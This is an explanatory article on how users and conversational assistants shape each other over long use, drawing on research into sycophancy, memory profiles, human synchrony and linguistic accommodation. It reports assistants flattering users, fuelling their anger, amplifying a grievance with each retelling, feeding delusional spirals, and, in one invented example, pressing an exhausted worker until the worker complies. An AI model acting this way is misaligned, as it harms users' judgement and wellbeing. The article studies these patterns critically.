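# Mutual adaptation between users and conversational assistants

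## What is a mutual adaptation loop?

A mutual adaptation loop is a process in which a user changes a conversational assistant's replies and those replies change the user, repeatedly. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to what a person types. People who use an assistant for months often change how they write to it, and sometimes what they think. The assistant's replies also change, because the model has more and more of the person's words to work from.

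Suppose a schoolteacher starts using an assistant to draft emails to parents. In the first week she writes long instructions and asks for most of the drafts to be shorter and warmer. By the third week the drafts are short and warm without her asking, her requests are one line long, and she has begun to write her own emails in the same style. She also mentions a colleague who always leaves her with the photocopying, and the assistant responds with sympathy. The next time she tells the story a little more bitterly, and the assistant, which has only her account to go on, responds with a little more indignation. In week five she asks for help with a formal complaint, which she would not have considered in week one.

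The emails show the product working as intended. The complaint is harder to judge, since the colleague may well deserve it. Both arose through coupling, which means that one party's next state depends on the other's present state. A loop requires coupling in both directions.

Interviews show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked over several sessions with a chatbot named Day. Day asked for more when they answered evasively and dropped a topic when they set clear limits, while the participants learned when to take the lead and when to hand it over. Many of them spoke of "meeting halfway", though one felt dragged along at Day's pace. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) opens with a darker example, invented for illustration. An office worker writes shorter prompts as the assistant fills in more of the gaps,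 and starts to mix complaints about the job in with the tasks. One midnight the worker, exhausted, refuses to write a report. The assistant keeps pressing until the worker gives in. The report gets done, and the worker trusts the assistant more.

### What can change in an assistant

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns text into a reply. They don't change during use, so unless the company has switched models, the assistant the teacher uses has the same weights in week five as it had in week one.

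The difference is in the context, the text the model reads before each reply, which includes the conversation so far and grows with every exchange. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks in a single conversation, and their website sent the full history to the model with each new query. The average participant made 90 queries and built up about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, or roughly 25,000 words.

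The model's earlier replies sit in the context next to the user's messages, and models tend to continue in line with what they have already written, a tendency known as self-consistency. Yao emphasizes this tendency. Once a guess about the user appears in a reply, it becomes material for the next guess, so the newest message constrains the answer less and less. In the midnight scene, a plain refusal ends up as a request for an easier way to write the report. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the mechanism it relies on is how these systems take in text.

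Starting a new chat used to empty the context, but many assistants now keep a memory profile, a set of stored facts about the user that the system adds to the context of later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the assistant could save notes, mostly when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025, the company added a background process that reads past chats and writes the memory automatically. It began rolling out a more capable version on 4 June 2026, which Bonifacic (2026) covered the same day in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. One of the company's examples is a question about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, whereas with memory it names the user's camera, housing and strobes and recommends a particular trigger.

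Users have some control over this. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes separate settings for saved details and for the use of past chats, and the newer system shows a summary that people can correct. But the summary doesn't show which stored item influenced a given answer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises a related concern that people see the conversation but may not see the profile or the objective that steers the adaptation. The profile's contents matter because profiles raised sycophancy in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested.

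A model's weights do change between versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company has a model write several responses to a prompt, rates them with a mixture of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some of those signals can come from users. An update in April 2025 added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left the relevant setting on, though it excludes business and education customers by default.

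An assistant can adapt within one conversation, across many conversations, and from one model to its successor. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* makes the same distinction between context, stored information and model parameters. The timescales differ in who influences the assistant. Within a conversation or through a memory profile, the teacher shapes only her own assistant. In training, her ratings join those from a user base that OpenAI puts in the hundreds of millions, and she gets back a model shaped by other people's approval. The loop at that level runs between a population and a product, so she could be part of it even if she had never rated a response.

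The user's side is not divided in this way. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) list several ways users and assistants shape each other. Users state preferences, and they also reveal them by what they rephrase or abandon. They learn which phrasings work. Over time, exchanges settle into routines, such as a usual greeting and tone, which people notice only when something disrupts them. Stating a preference can change the next reply, while a routine takes weeks to form. Users carry what they have learned into the next conversation whether memory is on or off, so deleting a chat resets only the assistant.

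### Sycophancy, dependence and convergence

Public discussion tends to run several outcomes of long use together. Three of them need separate definitions, because they call for different evidence.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. Jain and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In agreement sycophancy, the assistant excessively affirms the user's good opinion of themselves, for example by telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. In perspective sycophancy, the assistant excessively reflects the user's viewpoint, which it can do without explicitly agreeing, for example by slanting an explanation of a tax bill toward the user's politics. OpenAI used the term more broadly in its account of its April 2025 update, to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

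All of these definitions depend on a judgement about what is excessive. Mirroring, in which the assistant reflects the user's style, views or mood, is not inherently sycophantic. Answering short messages briefly is polite, and agreeing with a user who is right is accurate. For political framing, there may be no neutral point from which to measure excess, and Jain and colleagues concede that the line there is normative.

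Dependence is reliance on the assistant that is hard to reduce, or that displaces the user's own judgement or support from other people. Heavy use alone isn't dependence. An accountant may use a spreadsheet every working day without being dependent on it in this sense.

Convergence means that the user and the assistant become more alike in language, mood or opinion. Beliefs converge when the user's views and the claims in the assistant's replies become more similar. The user, the assistant or both may have changed, and the view they converge on may be true or false.

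Any one of these can turn up alone:

- A man shows an assistant a business plan that he privately thinks is mediocre, and the reply calls it brilliant. He rolls his eyes and rings his accountant. That is sycophancy, but he doesn't rely on the assistant, and the distance between his opinion and the reply is as wide as it was.
- A translator runs every sentence past an assistant that is blunt and nearly always right. After a year she can't bring herself to send a page without it. She has become dependent on something that never flattered her, and the two had no disagreement to close.
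- A woman believes that her new tablets are safe with alcohol. The assistant disagrees and points her to the leaflet, she reads it, and she changes her mind. Their beliefs have converged, to her benefit, and she may not open the app again for a month.

All three outcomes can arise without a loop. An assistant can flatter in its first reply, before it has anything to adapt to, and people became dependent on satnavs that never adapted to them. Finding one of these outcomes in long-term users is therefore weak evidence about how it arose. A loop could, however, make the outcome grow over time. Fabes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which flattery raises the user's confidence while accuracy stays the same. If the belief is false and the user's confidence in it keeps rising across conversations with an assistant, the result is a delusional spiral.

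### A model with two variables

A small piece of algebra shows when coupling produces growth. The numbers below are illustrations and don't come from data.

Let x be the strength of some feeling or belief in the user, say the teacher's resentment of her colleague, and let y be the strength with which the assistant's replies express it. Zero is neutral. At each step both parties keep a fraction a of their own previous level and take on a fraction b of the other's:

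x(t+1) = a x(t) + b y(t)

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b x(t)

Here a is persistence and b is coupling. Adding the two equations shows that the sum x + y is multiplied by a + b at every step, and subtracting them shows that the gap x − y is multiplied by a − b. The sum and the gap therefore evolve independently.

When a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, each step multiplies the sum by 0.9 and the gap by 0.5. The two parties quickly become similar, and the feeling they share fades. If the coupling b rises to 0.35 and a stays the same, the gap closes faster, shrinking to 0.35 of its size at each step, but the sum now grows by 5% per step. The table follows a user who starts at 10 and an assistant that starts at 0.

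| Step | User, b = 0.2 | Assistant, b = 0.2 | User, b = 0.35 | Assistant, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The parties converge under both settings, but only the stronger coupling leads to amplification, meaning that a shared belief or feeling grows beyond where either party began. Amplification also takes time to appear. With b = 0.35, the user's level first falls to about 6 at the third step and doesn't pass its starting point until the fifteenth. A researcher who stopped after three steps would report that talking to the assistant had calmed the user.

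When b is zero, neither party influences the other, and each level fades independently. The gap between them still shrinks, to 0.7 times its previous size at each step. Two parties can therefore grow more alike merely because both are returning to normal, so convergence alone is poor evidence that either one influences the other, let alone that there is a loop.

Real couplings are unlikely to be equal. If the user takes on a fraction b₁ of the assistant's level and the assistant takes on a fraction b₂ of the user's, the long-run growth factor becomes a + √(b₁b₂). With a = 0.7, escalation requires b₁b₂ to exceed 0.09. If the assistant mirrors heavily (b₂ = 0.9), the user needs to be only slightly impressionable (b₁ above 0.1) for the feeling to escalate. If either coupling is zero, the feeling won't keep growing, however responsive the other side is.

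Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, reaches a similar threshold while studying the design of experiments on language models. Li's equations have no persistence term. The user's next prompt depends on the last response with sensitivity γ_P, the response depends on the prompt with sensitivity γ_M, and each full turn multiplies a disturbance by γ_Pγ_M. Disturbances fade if this product is below 1, persist if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a comparable condition for lasting, confident error in groups whose members update on one another's stated beliefs. The matrix of trust between the members must have a spectral radius above 1 (in the two-variable model, the spectral radius is a + b). In the paper's example, with N = 101, it is enough that the people and the AI each give the other's reported belief a weight above 0.1, so even weak ties seem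 able to escalate when a single model has ties to everyone.

This model is linear, but people's behaviour isn't. Conviction can't keep growing by 5 per cent on a scale that has a maximum, and Li makes the same reservation about bounded measures. The coupling can also change, since a user who gets tired of being flattered stops listening, which lowers b₁. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that other forces pull people and AI away from lock-in, and leaves open how those forces interact with the feedback. The algebra is useful for distinguishing convergence from amplification, but it can't establish which side of the threshold a real pair is on.

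### What would show a loop

To show a loop, a researcher has to show influence in both directions, and preferably that the influence comes back round.

Most experimental designs hold one party's behaviour fixed. Jain and colleagues compared replies that models generated with and without a participant's accumulated context. This isolates the user's effect on the assistant, because the participants' words were already recorded and could not change in response to the new replies. The opposite design isolates the assistant's effect on the user by randomly assigning people to an assistant with set behaviour, flattering or neutral, and measuring how they change. Either design can be sound, but fixing the assistant's behaviour tests only half of the loop, because participants cannot change how it behaves next.

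Li gives an example of how much an evaluation can miss with a frozen user. Two models draft emails, and model B does at least as well as model A on both routine and difficult requests, so replaying the same stored prompts to both never puts B behind. But B's routine drafts are so good that most live users go on to try difficult requests, where B fails more often than on routine ones. Over two turns, B therefore scores about 81 per cent and A about 87, even though B is the better model. Randomising live users between the models captures this change in requests, which a replay leaves out, so comparing the two results gives an idea of how much the users' adaptation contributes.

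A direct test of the loop would block influence in one direction and leave it intact in the other. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same assistant for six weeks. For one group, the assistant would keep a full memory profile of each user. For the other, the profile would include facts but leave out opinions and moods. Both groups could still be influenced by what they read. If views harden more in the group with the full profile, the route from user to assistant and back contributes to the hardening. Removing memory altogether would be a cruder test because it would also make the assistant less useful, and people might use it less.

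Another option is to disturb one side at random and track the effect. For a random half of users, the assistant leans towards agreement for a few days and then returns to normal. But the agreeable replies stay in the context and can influence later replies directly, without any change in the user. In the two-variable model with b = 0.35, a disturbance of 1 on the assistant's side leaves 0.61 there two steps later, of which 0.49 is persistence and only 0.12 has passed through the user. The experimenter would need to delete the agreeable replies from the context and from the assistant's memory, so that any remaining lean towards agreement had come through the user.

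Nobody can ethically run such experiments on the most serious outcomes. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) instead tested the loop statistically, using chat logs from people who had suffered delusional episodes. They modelled influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages. When they removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted worse. This test follows the logic of Granger causality, in which one series "causes" another, in a limited sense, if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Mehta and colleagues note that time order is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it. For example, several sleepless nights could make a user's messages stranger and also draw stranger replies, even if the replies had no effect on the user.

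Study length is a further obstacle. Fabes and colleagues point out that a ten-minute session with a chatbot leaves almost no room for adaptation, while after hundreds of exchanges two participants in the same experimental condition may no longer have equivalent assistants. They want researchers to measure that divergence as part of the result, but few have so far. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, counts eight works on systems that adapt to people, twelve on people who adapt to systems and seven on mutual adaptation. It finds almost no work that measures how the loop itself performs over time.

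## When is mutual influence between people healthy, and when is it harmful?

Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony*, trace research on mutual influence between people back about seventy years, to a study in which psychiatrists' and patients' heart rates often rose and fell together during interviews. The researchers tentatively read this as a sign of rapport. Synchrony is the usual name for such coordination in time, whether of behaviour, feelings or bodily states. Co-regulation is narrower and means that two people steady each other's emotional states through their interaction, so two people who talk each other into a panic are in synchrony but aren't co-regulating.

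### Caregivers and infants

The case that synchrony is good for people is strongest in infancy. Young babies have little ability to calm themselves, so their caregivers do much of the calming. Koole and Tschacher (2016), in *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, summarise research by the developmental psychologist Ruth Feldman and others. Within hours of birth, mothers talk to and touch the baby when it is alert. By nine months, parent and child exchange emotional signals in bursts of about ten seconds. Children whose emotions were more in step with their mothers' at nine months had better self-control at age two, even after the researchers allowed for temperament, IQ and the mother's style. Another study found that greater synchrony between parent and child predicted better emotional regulation over ten years. The child seems to gain an ability to regulate its emotions even when the parent is absent.

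The psychologist Edward Tronick thinks even the best caregivers miss some of a baby's signals. In his model, which *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* describes, caregiver and baby keep moving between matched and mismatched states. A mismatch, such as a mother offering another round of peekaboo when her baby needs a rest, is mildly stressful. It ends when she works out what the baby needs or the baby adjusts to her. Tronick calls this reparation, and he thinks the repeated cycle shapes how infants learn to manage their own states. Periods without coordination are also normal. In one study covered by *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, a review of research on mothers and infants, coordinated vocal interaction took up 22% of the time at four months and 34% at seven.

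Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues (2001) studied how coordination between infants and adults relates to secure attachment. They recorded 88 four-month-olds with their mothers and with a stranger, and measured how closely the timing of each partner's sounds and pauses followed the other's. Securely attached infants use contact with their caregiver to recover from distress, which researchers test by having the mother leave the room briefly and come back. Moderate coordination predicted the most secure attachment at 12 months, while close coordination with a stranger in the laboratory predicted the highest cognitive test scores at that age. The best degree of coordination therefore depended on the partner, the setting and the outcome being predicted.

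Later evidence only partly supports the idea that a middle range of coordination is healthiest. In *The origins of 12-month attachment*, Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues (2010) coded the behaviour of 84 mother-infant pairs second by second. Insecure attachment was associated with more coordination than in secure pairs on some measures and less on others, depending on whose behaviour they examined and whether it was gaze, facial expression or touch. The mother's coordination with her infant, which most theories had treated as central, had the fewest links with attachment.

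Mitsven, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the mid-range model*, used a much larger sample of 625 mothers and infants, many of them poor and some with prenatal drug exposure. They estimated how closely each mother's expression followed her four-month-old's from second to second, then assessed the infant's attachment at 18 months. Disorganised attachment, in which infants respond to the mother in contradictory or fearful ways, was found in 57 infants and was more likely when the mother's responsiveness was very high or very low. The published coefficients imply a risk of roughly 7% for a mother of average responsiveness, 13% for one two standard deviations above average and 22% for one two below. The study is good evidence that the extremes carry risk, but responsiveness did not distinguish secure infants from insecure ones, so it provides no evidence that moderate responsiveness produces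 security.

Mitsven and colleagues also distinguish this second-by-second reactivity from sensitivity, meaning warmth and attention to what the child needs, which is the most consistent predictor of secure attachment. A mother can react to every change in her baby's face and still misjudge what the baby wants. Infants also seem to lose interest in perfect responsiveness early. Beebe and colleagues describe experiments by György Gergely and others in which infant and mother sat side by side, separated by a barrier, and could see each other only in a mirror. For the first two or three months, infants preferred their own reflection, which moved exactly when they did, but after that they preferred their mother's.

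### Couples, therapists and the calming partner

Researchers have used "co-regulation" to mean several things that happen between adults, including one partner catching the other's bad mood. A stricter definition requires that influence run both ways and that the pair's emotions settle again after a disturbance. *Distinguishing emotional coregulation from codysregulation*, a study of 39 couples who discussed their shared lifestyle, looks for this settling by checking whether the partners' linked emotions swing less and less as the conversation goes on. Koole and Tschacher warn that partners who merely match each other can easily escalate their emotions instead, which is co-dysregulation.

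The two-variable model from the previous section shows why the direction of a partner's response matters as well as its strength. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.35, the shared feeling grew. Suppose that the second party now responds to distress by becoming calmer than usual, with the same strength:

y(t+1) = a y(t) − b x(t)

The first party's equation is unchanged. Both people's levels now oscillate around neutral, and each step multiplies the overall disturbance, √(x² + y²), by √(a² + b²) = 0.78. The table shows the distressed person's level with three kinds of partner.

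| Step | Partner matches | Partner stays level | Partner leans the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 1.7 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

When one person is distressed, a partner who stays calm provides most of the benefit. Responding with the opposite emotion works faster but overshoots, and in real interactions it can go badly wrong. Beebe and colleagues found that mothers of infants who later showed disorganised attachment were more likely to smile or look surprised when the baby was distressed. A distressed person presumably needs some sign that the other person has noticed.

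Patients and therapists tend to synchronize in vocal pitch, movement and skin conductance. Koole and Tschacher propose that this helps build their working relationship, known as the alliance. Across 190 studies, the quality of the alliance accounted for about 7% of the variation in therapy outcomes. But Koole and Tschacher argue that when a patient becomes upset, it won't help for the therapist to become equally upset. The therapist has to find a complementary response that brings both of them back to balance, and over months the patient should learn to regain balance alone.

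Some following by therapists does seem to help patients. The editorial *New horizons in human bonds* (Tourunen, Tschacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tracked whether patients or therapists led changes in skin conductance, a measure of arousal. When the therapist's arousal followed the patient's, the bond was stronger and patients reported less distress in the session. That would fit Koole and Tschacher's account if the therapists' arousal rose briefly with the patients' and then fell again.

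According to the theory of flexible synchrony, developed by Ilanit Gordon and colleagues, people in an interaction feel pulled both to coordinate and to act independently, and the healthy capacity is to move between the two as the situation requires. Konrad, Gerloff and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, similarly suggest that successful interaction may require getting out of sync as well as into it. When a student panics the night before an exam, her friend may start by talking fast and taking the worry seriously, and then slow down. If the friend can't slow down, they both end up panicking, but if she never shares the worry, the student may feel that nobody is listening. A high average synchrony score is therefore ambiguous, because it could come from a pair that coordinates well or from one that can't stop coordinating.

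### A cost to self-regulation

Galbusera, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Interpersonal synchrony feels good but impedes self-regulation of affect*, asked whether people who synchronize with someone else become less able to manage their own feelings. They recruited 66 adults aged 20 to 35 and paired them at random with strangers. Each participant warmed up for five minutes facing the wall. Each pair then turned around and improvised "a conversation without words" for five minutes, using their whole bodies and moving continuously. They could not touch or enter each other's half of the marked floor.

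Motion-tracking cameras followed 11 segments of each person's body. The researchers calculated how closely the two people's movements tracked each other, allowing for short delays. They made the same calculation within each body to see how closely a person's own limbs moved together. Before the warm-up and again after the task, participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and their control over their emotions.

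Galbusera and colleagues found that mood improved on average, and improved more in pairs that were more synchronized. One standard deviation more synchrony between partners was associated with 0.31 of a standard deviation more positive feeling. But people in those pairs also reported more difficulty modulating their emotions, on a scale from feeling in control to feeling overwhelmed. The estimate was 0.23 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). The researchers suggest that people who rely on an interaction to regulate their feelings put in less effort themselves, and then feel less able to do it on their own. Synchrony within a person's own body tended to be associated with less positive feeling and slightly better control.

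The word "impedes" in the title implies causation, but the study had no control condition, and Galbusera and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish causes. The finding also rests on one subscale. The total score for difficulties in emotion regulation showed no relation to synchrony, and the result for a measure of self-control was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.087).

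The statistics are another reason for caution. Synchrony between partners and synchrony within each body correlated at 0.83, and the model estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. When two measures are this closely correlated, such estimates can be unstable in a sample of 33 pairs, and opposite signs for the two effects are a common warning of this. Within-body synchrony had almost no relation to emotional difficulty (0.01) until the researchers added synchrony between partners to the model, which changed the relation to −0.18.

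The result is suggestive, but a larger experiment that assigned pairs to high or low synchrony would provide much stronger evidence. The method is still useful because Galbusera and colleagues measured how good an interaction felt separately from how people managed their feelings afterwards. Most studies of synchrony had looked only at how the interaction felt.

### Coupling that does harm

Partners in unhappy relationships often have closely synchronized bodily responses. Danyluck and colleagues describe an influential study by Robert Levenson and John Gottman in which dissatisfied couples showed more bodily synchrony during conflict than satisfied ones. *Physiological attunement and flourishing*, a review of relationships and health, includes later examples. Synchrony of heart-rate variability during marital conflict predicted higher levels of IL-6, a protein that promotes inflammation.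 In a longitudinal study, partners whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose and fell together more closely went on to have higher levels of harmful cholesterol. Thorson and West found that people whose bodies responded more to a partner's bodily responses had less stable responses of their own.

Closely matched cortisol levels in couples have been linked to both strain and pleasant contact. *A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Gifford, Marmelat and Beadle, 2021) describes a study of 19 couples in which cortisol after waking matched more closely in those with more strain and disagreement. It also describes research on two groups of older couples, of 85 and 77 couples, whose cortisol moved together more when they had recently had pleasant contact. Matching hormone levels may mean that two people affect each other, or only that they share the same daily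 experiences, and they don't show whether either person is better off as a result.

Friends can harm each other just by talking. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly discuss the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on the bad feelings. Schoolchildren who did this more reported closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A survey at a single time can't show whether the co-rumination or the symptoms came first, since unhappy children have more to talk about. Still, co-rumination is the closest human parallel to the schoolteacher's complaints about her colleague. Sympathy encourages friends to keep retelling a problem, which brings them closer without solving it.

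Moving in synchrony may also make people easier to influence. Galbusera and colleagues cite research in which synchrony made people feel more similar to others, more dependent on them, and in some cases partly merged with them. Tourunen and colleagues note that researchers have linked synchrony with conformity and obedience to instructions to commit destructive acts. The closeness that makes people more willing to help a partner could plausibly make them more willing to go along with a bad request.

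### Disputes over measurement and cause

Researchers disagree about what synchrony indicates. Danyluck and colleagues point out that a faster heartbeat can come from threat, joy, mental effort or heat. Two people whose hearts speed up together may both be afraid, or they may both have climbed a flight of stairs. Lettieri (2026), in *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction*, reports that effects in studies of bodily synchrony are small and vary widely. Synchrony in brain activity, bodily signals and movement is often only weakly related across the three, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

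Scores also depend on technical choices. Koole and Tschacher describe a study of 51 pairs in conversation, in which the partners' body movements were related within windows of about six seconds but no more than expected by chance beyond that. A researcher who chose a much longer window could have missed the relationship.

People who like each other pay attention to each other, and attention may be enough to synchronise them, in which case synchrony would be a by-product of a good relationship. Experiments can test whether synchrony itself has an effect by assigning people to move in time. Gifford and colleagues describe studies in which students liked an experimenter more after tapping in time with them, and in which people more often helped a partner who had tapped in time with them. In a virtual-reality study that Tourunen and colleagues summarise, people drummed with a virtual partner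 while the researchers checked that the intended synchrony had occurred. Drumming in time increased feelings of affiliation and, when the partner appeared to belong to another ethnic group, also increased trust and reduced prejudice towards that group. The check mattered because preschoolers in another study were equally poorly synchronised whether or not the researchers had assigned them to move in time.

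Experiments provide fairly good evidence that synchrony briefly increases liking and helping. Most claims about lasting benefit and harm concern attachment, inflammation and self-regulation, where the evidence is correlational. Konrad and colleagues searched for treatments that act directly on synchrony between brains and found no randomised controlled trial that had proved one effective for autism, social anxiety or attachment disorder.

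### Five tests of healthy coupling

The amount of synchrony is a poor guide to whether mutual influence is healthy, so it makes more sense to ask what a pair can do. The research suggests five questions, though nobody has validated them as a set and the evidence behind them is uneven.

1. Can the pair leave synchrony? Either person should be able to be cheerful, bored or calm while the other is not.
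2. Does disagreement get repaired? In Tronick's model mismatches are normal, and the pair needs to recover from them. A pair that never disagrees gets no practice.
3. Does one party steady the other instead of matching distress? The role can change hands, and in a marriage it probably should.
4. Does each keep the ability to self-regulate? This needs checking when the two are apart. Feldman's findings on children are encouraging here, while those of Galbusera and colleagues suggest a possible cost.
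5. Do outside relationships remain? The synchrony studies have least to say about this one. The reasoning is that outsiders can notice when a pair has drifted, and that in folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion, the two have often cut themselves off from everyone else.

For example, two sisters might phone each other every evening about their mother's illness. On a good night, only one of them is frightened, or one says they have been unfair to the consultant and the conversation is tense for a minute. They end up with a list of questions for the next appointment, and both sleep. On a bad night, each finds a new symptom to worry about, and afterwards neither can settle without ringing back. The sisters might call both conversations supportive, and the second might well score higher on a measure of synchrony.

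### Does any of this apply to an assistant?

Unlike nearly everyone in the studies above, an assistant has no body, no needs of its own and hardly any limit on its availability.

One argument for the analogy is that coupling doesn't require a mind. Koole and Tschacher describe how the seventeenth-century scientist Christiaan Huygens saw two pendulum clocks hanging from one wooden beam fall into step, because each moved the other slightly through the wood. An assistant's replies depend on the user's words through the context, which is enough for coupling on its side. On the user's side, the drumming experiment shows that a person can come to like a partner that has no feelings. At least one harmful pattern, co-rumination, also happens entirely through words. It needs only a partner willing to go over the problem again, and an assistant will do that even when a friend would be asleep.

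One argument against applying these findings to assistants is that co-regulation, by definition, steadies both parties. An assistant has no heart rate or stress hormones to settle, so at most it can calm the user, as a level-headed stranger might. Much of the evidence also concerns signals that typed conversation lacks, such as movements coordinated within a few seconds. The attachment findings come from four-month-old babies, who are still learning to regulate themselves, whereas most adults already can. The mid-range research doesn't show how responsive software should be to an adult user.

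A deeper difference is that an assistant has no needs of its own. Between people, mismatches often arise unplanned. A mother is tired, or a friend wants to talk about her own bad day, and the other person has something to adjust to. Assistants also misunderstand people, but when users correct them, the assistant usually does the adjusting. A user may learn to phrase requests better and still get little practice in accommodating someone else's wishes. Whether that matters to an adult with plenty of other company is unknown.

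The same lack could also be an advantage. An assistant has no panic of its own to contain, so it could be the level partner in the table above for as long as the user liked, without the strain this puts on a human carer. An assistant that expresses a little more indignation each time the teacher tells her story is a matching partner, whether or not it feels anything. The third test therefore transfers well, because it depends on how the replies respond to distress, which researchers can assess from a transcript. The tests of self-regulation and outside relationships transfer too, because they concern only the user, and trials of emotional support from chatbots can measure both. Repair fits less well, since only one party has anything at stake.

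Leaving synchrony is harder with an assistant than with a person. A friend who has heard enough changes the subject or goes to bed, even if the distressed person would have carried on. An assistant normally replies for as long as the user keeps writing. Unless its designers have built in a way to slow down or stop, the user has to be the one to end the conversation, often when they are least able to.

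## Do users and assistants come to write alike?

People who talk to each other tend to pick up one another's words, sentence patterns and speech rate, usually without noticing. Linguists call this linguistic accommodation. It is a convenient way to study mutual adaptation between users and assistants, because a chat log contains everything both parties wrote but only hints of what the user felt or believed.

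There are two main explanations for why people match another's style. According to Communication Accommodation Theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles and others developed, people move towards someone's style to win approval or make themselves understood, and away from it to keep their distance. The other is priming, in which a word that someone has just heard comes to mind more easily. Priming should work whether the word came from a person or a machine, but people may not want a machine's approval.

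### Picking up a partner's words

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes experiments in which pairs of people who couldn't see each other arranged identical sets of picture cards. When a set contained several fish, the pair needed a label such as "the rainbow fish". In a later set with only one fish, "fish" would have been enough, yet speakers kept the longer label about half the time. They did so more often with the same partner than with a new one. Brennan calls this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of a thing in a particular way.

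Brennan and her colleagues had students query a database through a simulated computer interface. A student might ask which college someone attended and get an answer that used the word "school" instead. In typed conversations, students switched to the computer's word 37% of the time, even though the answer showed that the computer had handled the original word. They switched 94% of the time when the computer first asked whether by "college" they meant "school". In spoken conversations, they switched 58% of the time without that question and 88% of the time with it.

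The students may have had a different motive from the people with the cards. Brennan mentions a proposal that people adopt a computer's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, 2010) concludes that people generally align more with computers than with other people, and that more of this alignment is meant to get the message across. Current assistants handle "college" and "school" equally well, so this motive has probably weakened since the 1990s.

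### Measuring convergence

To compare the two sides of a conversation, researchers need a measure that treats each side separately. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee proposed one in 2011. For a feature such as a negation ("not", "never"), the convergence of speaker B towards speaker A is:

P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's message had it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

Suppose the schoolteacher sends her assistant 200 messages, 50 of which contain a negation. The assistant uses a negation in 80 of its 200 replies (40%) and in 30 of its 50 replies to messages with a negation (60%), so its score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The teacher's score depends on what she writes after each reply. If 28% of her messages contain a negation after a reply that had one, compared with 25% overall, her score is 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03. A score of zero means the partner's use of the feature makes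 no difference, and a negative score means the speaker tends to avoid the feature after the partner has used it.

Subtracting the overall rate prevents habitual word use from counting as a response to the user, but it also limits how high the score can go. A 300-word reply almost always contains "the", whatever the user wrote, so the score can show little convergence on articles.

### ChatGPT and its users

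In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied this measure to WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The study sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and scored function words and common nouns. Function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, serve a grammatical purpose and depend little on the topic. The nouns were the 100 most frequent in each language, limited where possible to those with a synonym, so that writers had an alternative. For comparison, Blevins also scored two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system.

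| Who is responding (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | .068 | .442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | .022 | .104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | .020 | .103 |

When a user's message contained one of the nouns, ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it too. Users responded to ChatGPT much as people respond to each other. In all eight languages, ChatGPT scored roughly two to three times as high as its users on function words and three to four times as high on nouns.

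Some of the noun score reflects staying on topic, since a person who asks about a coding error expects a reply about the error and the code. The function-word result is harder to explain that way. Its largest component was negation, on which ChatGPT scored .213 and users .081, while the human comparisons showed no significant convergence.

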